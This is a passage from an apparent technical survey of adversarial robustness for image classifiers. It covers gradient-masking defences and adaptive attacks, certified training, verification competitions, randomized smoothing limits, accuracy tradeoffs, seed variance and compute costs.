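Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately disrupted gradients in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They replaced ReLU with an activation that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, where k is a fixed share of the layer's width.

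With k = 2, the k-winners-take-all activation turns the values 5, 3.1, 3.0 and 1 into 5, 3.1, 0 and 0. If the second value falls by 0.06 and the third rises by 0.06, the output becomes 5, 0, 3.06 and 0. A change of 0.06 in the input has changed one output by 3.1. The closer the second and third values are, the smaller the change that can swap them, so this activation has no Lipschitz constant. Sorting looks similar but limits perturbations, and would have changed no output here by more than 0.06.

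Xiao and colleagues argued that such jumps are dense enough across the possible inputs to largely prevent a gradient-based search, but don't harm training. In every case they tested, networks with the new activation resisted attacks better than ordinary ones, with or without adversarial training. The attacks included PGD and two other gradient-based methods. They also tried adversarial images made for a different network, a test that *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes as weak and not adapted to the defence.

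*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that the original tests were misleading because small input changes switch different units on and off, which makes the predictions jump and the gradient uninformative. The adaptive attack averaged over these jumps to estimate the gradient better, and ran PGD for 400 steps. *Beware the Black-Box* recounts that this attack showed the defence was vulnerable.

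Averaging works, and the staircase score is easy to attack, because the jumps in the score don't remove the loss's overall slope. Ordinary attacks miss this slope because they use the derivative at one point, which describes only the current step. Comparing the loss at many nearby points reveals it.

### A robust first layer

Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, propose a defence that changes only the first layer of an image classifier and needs no adversarial training on small images. In a 20-layer network, they enlarge the first convolution's filters from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15 pixels and increase their number from 16 to 256. They then add max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest in its 5 × 5 neighbourhood. They test robustness only with attacks and give no certificates. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

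| ℓ∞ budget | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.00 | 60.23 | 55.23 | 11.40 |
| 2/255 | 40.18 | 36.79 | 27.12 | 0.06 |
| 4/255 | 21.83 | 11.02 | 2.97 | 0.00 |
| 8/255 | 12.35 | 0.85 | 0.00 | not reported |

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, 40 steps of PGD did no more damage than a single step of FGSM, which is one warning sign that the resistance may not be real. The same happened in two other architectures with the new layer. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another five points, so PGD had missed some adversarial inputs. But a nearly linear loss over such a short distance could explain most of this pattern, because one full-sized step would then be close to the best possible attack. Accuracy also falls to zero as the budget grows, as it should, and the layer consists of ordinary operations with usable gradients, so the improvement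 at 1/255 is probably mostly real.

It is also small in practice, because 1/255 is a single brightness level. At the usual budget of 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. Even at 2/255, its 27.12% accuracy under attack is less than half the 65.20% that Melis and colleagues certified in 2026 with a different convolutional network.

Suresh and colleagues report that their network outperforms adversarial training, but they compared it with a network adversarially trained only on FGSM images. That baseline kept 36.47% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, while an adversarially trained network in a study by Melis and colleagues kept 72.41% at 2/255, though its architecture was different. On ImageNet, Suresh and colleagues found that the new layer wasn't enough by itself, so they added adversarial training.

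Max-pooling and the larger filters each contribute to the resistance. At 1/255, accuracy under PGD was 27.2% for the original network, 45.4% with only max-pooling, 45.5% with only larger filters, and 59.9% with all three changes. Removing max-pooling from the network with all three changes lowered its accuracy to 40.1%. Max-pooling can't enlarge an ℓ∞ perturbation, but the filters can, because a 15 × 15 filter adds up 675 colour values instead of 27 and the design sets no limit on its weights. Any protection from the filters therefore depends on training finding suitable weights, such as ones that blur the image.

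Suresh and colleagues also measured how well the layer filters out adversarial noise, but their measure is hard to interpret because it compares the change in the network's features with the highest brightness in the image rather than with the size of the features. A layer that divided all its features by ten would appear to filter noise ten times better, even though the next layer could undo the division by multiplying them by ten.

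### What can go wrong with a certificate

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks, but it can be undermined by rounding errors. Brau and colleagues point out that the theorems behind certificates are about real numbers, while the programs that issue them use rounded ones. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Two programs can therefore compute different scores for the same network and image because they add the same numbers in a different order. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when a margin barely exceeds the required value. A strict certifier has to round every bound in the safe direction and account for rounding in the classifier too.

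Mistakes in the bounds can be much larger than rounding errors. The bound may rest on an underestimated Lipschitz constant or on a wrong interval rule, like the one printed in the report by Agrawal and colleagues. A simple test would expose that rule by running the network on the original image and many random perturbations, and checking whether every unit stays within its computed interval. One violation proves that the bound is wrong, but the bound may still be wrong even if many checks find no violation. Attacking the certified images works the same way, since a single adversarial input within the certified radius refutes the certificate.

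Even a correct proof may not cover the relevant attack, for example if it uses a different norm from the attacker's budget or covers changes to the features instead of the image. Preprocessing can cause a similar error. Many programs divide CIFAR-10 colour values by their standard deviation, about 0.25, before passing them to the network. This makes a perturbation four times as large, so a radius of 0.1 measured after the division is only 0.025 in the original image.

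### What verification competitions can check

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared programs that try to prove or disprove properties of neural networks, such as robustness around a given image. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A program earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one, but the organizers usually don't know the correct answer in advance.

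Claims that a property is false are easy to check because the program must supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. In earlier years they allowed small violations of the input limits, which could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. One program might prove that a network is safe for perturbations up to 8/255, while another found an adversarial input just beyond that limit. In 2026, the input had to respect the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the program still earned its points, but the organizers didn't use that counterexample to penalize another program's proof.

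Claims that a property is true are much harder to check, because programs don't yet have to submit a proof that others can verify. A false claim goes unnoticed unless another program finds a valid counterexample or the organizers already know the answer. For example, SobolBox, one of the 13 programs, samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and declares a property true if it finds no violation. Its author says this isn't a sound proof. SobolBox declared 204 properties true in the main part of the competition, and the organizers recorded only two incorrect results for it. Most of its answers may well be right, but the competition rewards a correct guess as much as a proof.

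Two sets of test problems address this weakness. SAT ReLU turns 100 logical formulas into small networks. Half of the formulas have a solution and half don't, so the correct answers are known. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find. If a program declares one of these networks safe, the program has a bug. A program that passes both sets of tests may still have bugs that appear only in other networks.

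The published error counts also need careful interpretation. Agate had 955 incorrect results, but its author attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. An invalid counterexample is a different error from a proof of a false statement. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result. Vibecheck came second with none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

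A verifier can also run out of time before determining whether a network is robust on an image. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each test image for six networks with certified training, and it timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts. For CIFAR-10 perturbations of up to 2/255, it certified 66.04% of the images for one network and timed out on 6.58%. For a wider version, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. If all the timed-out images were robust, the robust accuracy would be 72.62% for the first network and 74.61% for the wider one, so the network with lower certified accuracy may be the more robust one.

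The competition offers little direct evidence about distance units, because the overview of its benchmarks lists no networks built from them. α,β-CROWN, a program for ordinary networks, could still test such a network. It already supports ReLU and max-pooling, which can express an ℓ∞ distance exactly because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Researchers could convert a small ℓ∞-distance net into this form and search for counterexamples within its certified radii. A valid counterexample would reveal an error in the certificate or its implementation.

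## What the resistance costs in accuracy and computation

Networks that resist perturbations make more mistakes on ordinary images, and many need more computation to train or certify. Both increases depend on the defence, the norm and the perturbation budget. CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 allows the broadest comparison because researchers have tried all the main defences there.

The table combines three sets of results. Melis and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network adversarially, then used it as the teacher for a second network of the same kind, whose training also included interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues timed interval training, ℓ∞-distance nets and SortNet on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, and collected the best results of 2022 for randomized smoothing. Lai and colleagues used ℓ∞ perturbations to attack BRONet, whose layers are bounded in ℓ2. Accuracies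 are in percent, and times for "all" cover the 10,000 test images.

| Budget | Defence | Unperturbed | Under attack | Certified | Training, seconds per epoch | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial training | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | – | fails within 1,000 s per image |
| | Interval bounds alone | 66.84 | – | 52.85 | 70.4 | 4 s for all |
| | Interval bounds and teacher | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | – | search by a verifier |
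| | Randomized smoothing | 78.8 | – | 62.6 | – | about 100,000 passes per image |
| | ℓ∞-distance net | 60.61 | 54.28 | 54.12 | 18.9 | 2 s for all |
| | SortNet with ordinary head | 67.72 | 57.83 | 56.94 | 13.4 | 8 s for all |
| | ℓ2-bounded layers | 81.6 | 68.8 | below 42.5 | – | one pass per image |
| 8/255 | Adversarial training | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 | – | fails within 1,000 s per image |
| | Interval bounds alone | 48.94 | – | 34.97 | 70.4 | 4 s for all |
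| | Interval bounds and teacher | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | – | search by a verifier |
| | Randomized smoothing | 52.3 | – | 25.2 | – | about 100,000 passes per image |
| | ℓ∞-distance net | 54.30 | 41.84 | 40.06 | 18.9 | 2 s for all |
| | SortNet | 54.84 | 41.50 | 40.39 | 14.0 | 8 s for all |
| | ℓ2-bounded layers | 81.6 | 21.0 | – | – | one pass per image |

Melis and colleagues used AutoAttack, which is stronger than the 100-step PGD that Zhang and colleagues used. The difference matters little for SortNet, because its certificates rule out almost all the additional errors a stronger attack could cause. BRONet's certified figure comes from an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which guarantees only 1.95/255 in ℓ∞, so the certified share at 2/255 must be slightly lower.

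At 8/255, SortNet is provably robust on 40.39% of the test images, and the adversarially trained network is robust on at most 41.99%. SortNet is therefore at most 1.6 points less robust than this network, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is 19 points lower.

Larger adversarially trained networks do much better than either. *VanillaBench* (2026) covers networks that correctly classify 27% to 64% of images under attack at 8/255 and 82% to 94% of unperturbed images. The strongest network in Wang's tests of distance-based final layers started from 74.1% accuracy under attack. A reference network in *VanillaBench* with no robust training reached 99.44% on unperturbed images. Someone who wants the most accurate robust classifier and doesn't need a proof would not choose bounded units today.

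### The best certified accuracies in 2026

Certified training of ordinary networks passed SortNet at 2/255 some time ago and now leads by about eight points. The network with a teacher is also more than eleven points more accurate on unperturbed images, so it leads however one weighs the two kinds of accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues gained more than a point on both measures for SABR, an interval method from 2022, just by tuning it better. The highest figure at this budget seems to be the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN certified for one of the networks it checked before the 2026 verification competition.

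SortNet has also lost its lead on larger datasets. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, Melis and colleagues report 28.19% certified accuracy, compared with 18.18% for SortNet. On the 64 × 64 pixel version of ImageNet, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports 14.12% certified and 28.62% unperturbed accuracy, compared with 9.54% and 14.79% for SortNet.

SortNet still led at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in the June 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues. Interval methods have improved little in that setting, from 34.97% in 2021 to 35.84% in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues gave four of these methods 300 tuning trials each and found them broadly comparable at 8/255. Plain interval training, the oldest of the four, was among the best choices when unperturbed accuracy matters most.

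*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this budget. If so, the difficulty may lie more in proving robustness than in achieving it, since adversarially trained ReLU networks of the same architecture do better under attack than the certified ones.

The highest certified accuracy found for perturbations of up to 8/255 is 41.78%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) reports this result for SortNet trained on additional generated images.

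### Why randomized smoothing gives little in ℓ∞

Suppose randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, and the winning class would get a share p of the votes if the voting went on forever. The prediction is then fixed within an ℓ2 radius of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28.

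The number of copies that vote limits the certified radius. If all of 100,000 copies receive the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.99993. This gives a certified radius of about 3.8σ, the largest possible for any image with that many copies.

For CIFAR-10, covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius √3,072 times as large, or 1.74. The noise level σ must then be at least 0.46, nearly half the range from black to white, and few small photographs remain recognizable under that much noise. A budget of 2/255 needs only σ = 0.11, which explains why smoothing does well at that budget. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph at 8/255, σ must be at least 3.2, more than three times the brightness range. Large images tolerate somewhat more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, but hardly that much more.

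Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues point to theorems showing that smoothing can't give useful ℓ∞ guarantees once the budget is much larger than 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, 1/√d is 4.6/255, between the two usual budgets, and for the ImageNet photograph it is 0.66/255.

### Is some loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness can require a loss of accuracy. They constructed data in which accuracy and robustness conflict for every possible classifier, whatever its units.

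The label is +1 or −1. One strong input equals the label in 95% of cases and its opposite otherwise. Each of 3,072 weak inputs equals 0.054 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak input is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of the weak inputs' average is correct in 99.9% of cases.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.108 can shift every weak input from an average of +0.054 to −0.054, or the reverse. The classifier that averages the weak inputs is then wrong in 99.9% of cases. A classifier that uses only the strong input keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.108 can't turn +1 into −1.

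No classifier can reach 99% accuracy on unperturbed data and also resist the attack. After the attack, an example with label +1 whose strong input is +1 looks like an unperturbed example with label −1 whose strong input is wrong. Examples with a wrong strong input make up 5% of the unperturbed data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four fifths of them right. It then misclassifies at least four fifths of the attacked examples that look like them, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%.

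This conflict does not seem to arise for images, because those from different classes are far apart. According to separations quoted by Zhang and colleagues, two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, while robustness at 8/255 requires a difference of only 0.063. For MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the separation is 0.738 and the required difference is 0.6. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest stored image is therefore accurate and robust on the stored images.

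The artificial data would also pass this test, however. Among 50,000 examples drawn from it, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one input, because with thousands of noisy inputs, some input nearly always differs a lot. Robustness to an attack budget of 0.108 requires a difference of only 0.216. The nearest-example classifier would therefore be robust on all 50,000 examples, but on new examples no classifier can avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. A large separation shows that some classifier is robust on the collected data, but not that training can find one that works on new data.

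The artificial example also does not show that photographs behave in the same way. People recognize photographs accurately and hardly notice changes of 8 brightness levels, so a rule that is both accurate and robust probably exists for most photographs at the usual perturbation budgets. If so, the losses in the table come mostly from the difficulty of learning such a rule and proving that it is robust.

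### Other causes of the loss

Part of the accuracy loss comes from training for a wide margin, which leads the network to misclassify some images that it could classify correctly by a narrow one. SortNet obeys the same 1-Lipschitz constraint at both budgets, but without a head it classifies 65.96% of unperturbed images correctly when trained for 2/255 and 54.84% when trained for 8/255. The main difference is in the loss function. Zhang and colleagues set the target margins at 16/255 and 48/255, respectively, because these values worked best in their search, although the certificates need only 4/255 and 16/255.

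Melis and colleagues saw a similar effect on TinyImageNet when they varied the weight of the interval bounds in their loss. As they lowered the weight, accuracy rose steadily on both unperturbed and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed once the weight was too small to keep the intervals narrow.

Requiring a proof of resistance also reduces accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained a certified network with the same architecture and budget as its teacher. On unperturbed images, it is 9 points less accurate than the teacher at 2/255 and 20 points less accurate at 8/255. Under attack, the differences are only 4 and 5 points. Making the network easy to analyse thus accounts for much of the lost accuracy.

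Bounded units remove the need to search for a proof of robustness, but their constraint applies to every possible input. A 1-Lipschitz network can't change its scores quickly anywhere, even to separate two similar classes. Adversarial training limits the network's response only near training images, so the scores can still change quickly between those images.

Limited capacity is another common explanation. Lai and colleagues use it to explain why their ℓ2-bounded networks failed to learn large margins, even with more weight on a loss term that rewards such margins. The explanation is less convincing for ℓ∞-distance nets. A two-layer network of about the usual size could in principle certify every CIFAR-10 training image, but the networks trained by gradient descent in 2021 classified fewer than 70% of these images correctly, even without perturbations.

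More training data helps, but not enough to close the gap. Altstidl and colleagues used artificial images for 70% of each epoch, made by a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Certified accuracy rose in all twelve SortNet configurations they trained this way. The largest rise, from 36.50% to 41.78%, came without SortNet's random dropping of values, which suggests that the dropping had mainly prevented overfitting. Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed between 52% and 55%. On CIFAR-100, generated images raised certified accuracy from 9.20% to 17.28%, but accuracy on unperturbed images rose only from 24.93% to 27.58%.

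The ℓ∞-distance net also improved, from 34.00% to 37.53% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues had reached 40.06% with their improved loss and no extra images, so the baseline in this experiment was probably not well trained.

The fully connected design may account for some of the remaining loss of accuracy, since ordinary networks also do worse on photographs when they lack information about neighbouring pixels. No experiment so far has separated this effect from any loss caused by the bounded units.

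### Differences between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ because training starts from random parameters and processes the images in random order. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this affects certified accuracy. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, varying only the random seed, and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each.

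All ten networks classified about 99.5% of the unperturbed digits correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these standard deviations with the improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, including those on ℓ∞-distance nets and LipNeXt. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and by their count none of the papers reported confidence intervals. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

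This conclusion goes too far, because the networks had only ordinary training. A verifier can prove very little about such networks, and the budget at which it starts to fail varies between them. Certified accuracy drops steeply around that budget. In the MNIST experiment, the average fell from 81.6% to 22.3% when the budget rose by half a brightness level, from 0.006 to 0.008. A small difference between two networks in where the drop begins therefore produces a very large difference in certified accuracy at 0.007.

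Networks trained for certification are far more consistent from run to run. SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points over the eight runs that Zhang and colleagues list in their appendix. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* gives averages over six runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.24 points at 2/255 and ±0.50 at 8/255. Its new method raised the average at 2/255 from 63.51% to 64.43%, probably a real gain. The increase at 8/255, from 34.89% to 35.05%, may be chance.

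SortNet's lead of 4.5 points at 8/255 is much too large to be due to the random seed, but the seed could explain its 0.33-point advantage over the ℓ∞-distance net. Differences of one or two points between single runs are harder to judge. The test set adds a standard error of about half a point, given 10,000 images and an accuracy near 40%.

Tuning can change certified accuracy by several points. When Melis and colleagues retrained the competing distillation method with their own settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with the published 64.60%. They acknowledge that further tuning might narrow this gap. A lead of one or two points means little unless both methods had several runs and equally careful tuning.

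### The cost of training and certification

SortNet certifies a CIFAR-10 image in a single forward pass, which takes less than a millisecond on the RTX 3090. The ℓ∞-distance net takes about a fifth as long. Brau and colleagues consider this the least computation currently known to provide a guarantee. Interval bounds alone require almost as little, but the best results for ordinary networks also depend on a verifier that searches for a proof when the interval bounds fail.

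That search can take a long time. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying networks trained with one interval method and 1,585 hours verifying those trained with another. Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing how the methods compared. Even 100 seconds is too long for checking whether a prediction is safe while a camera or car is in use. Smoothing is also slow, because classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image takes 100,000 forward passes.

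SortNet also trains quickly per epoch, taking 13 to 14 seconds, compared with 70 for interval training and 87 for CROWN-IBP on the same card. But Zhang and colleagues trained it for 3,000 epochs, which took nearly 12 hours. Interval training would take less time overall if it finished within about 600 epochs. Training SortNet for fewer epochs loses little certified accuracy. After 1,800 epochs, or about seven hours, it reached 56.05% at 2/255 and 39.81% at 8/255.

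Units that take a maximum benefit less from modern hardware than linear units do, although both need about the same number of steps. A linear layer is a matrix multiplication, and graphics processors have circuits that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once. These circuits can't take a maximum, so the distance layer has to run on the general-purpose cores. On Nvidia's H100 processor, those cores perform at most about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, while the matrix circuits reach nearly 1,000 trillion at 16-bit precision. Squared ℓ2 distances don't have this disadvantage, because computing them is mostly matrix multiplication.

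SortNet recovers some of the lost speed during training because it randomly drops values. One layer doesn't have to compute a dropped value, and the next doesn't have to process it. If the layers drop a quarter of their values, only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the work remains. The processor works efficiently only if many images follow the same instructions, so Zhang and colleagues let groups of 32 images share the same dropped values. They found that an epoch took about a quarter less time than for the ℓ∞-distance net.

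The computation required has limited the size of these networks. In a fully connected network, doubling the number of units in every layer quadruples the computation. Altstidl and colleagues increased certified accuracy by enlarging their ℓ2-bounded networks, but found that the same experiment required too much computation for SortNet and the ℓ∞-distance net. The largest SortNet that Zhang and colleagues trained has 204 million parameters. Hu and colleagues reached two billion parameters with LipNeXt, which relies on matrix multiplication.
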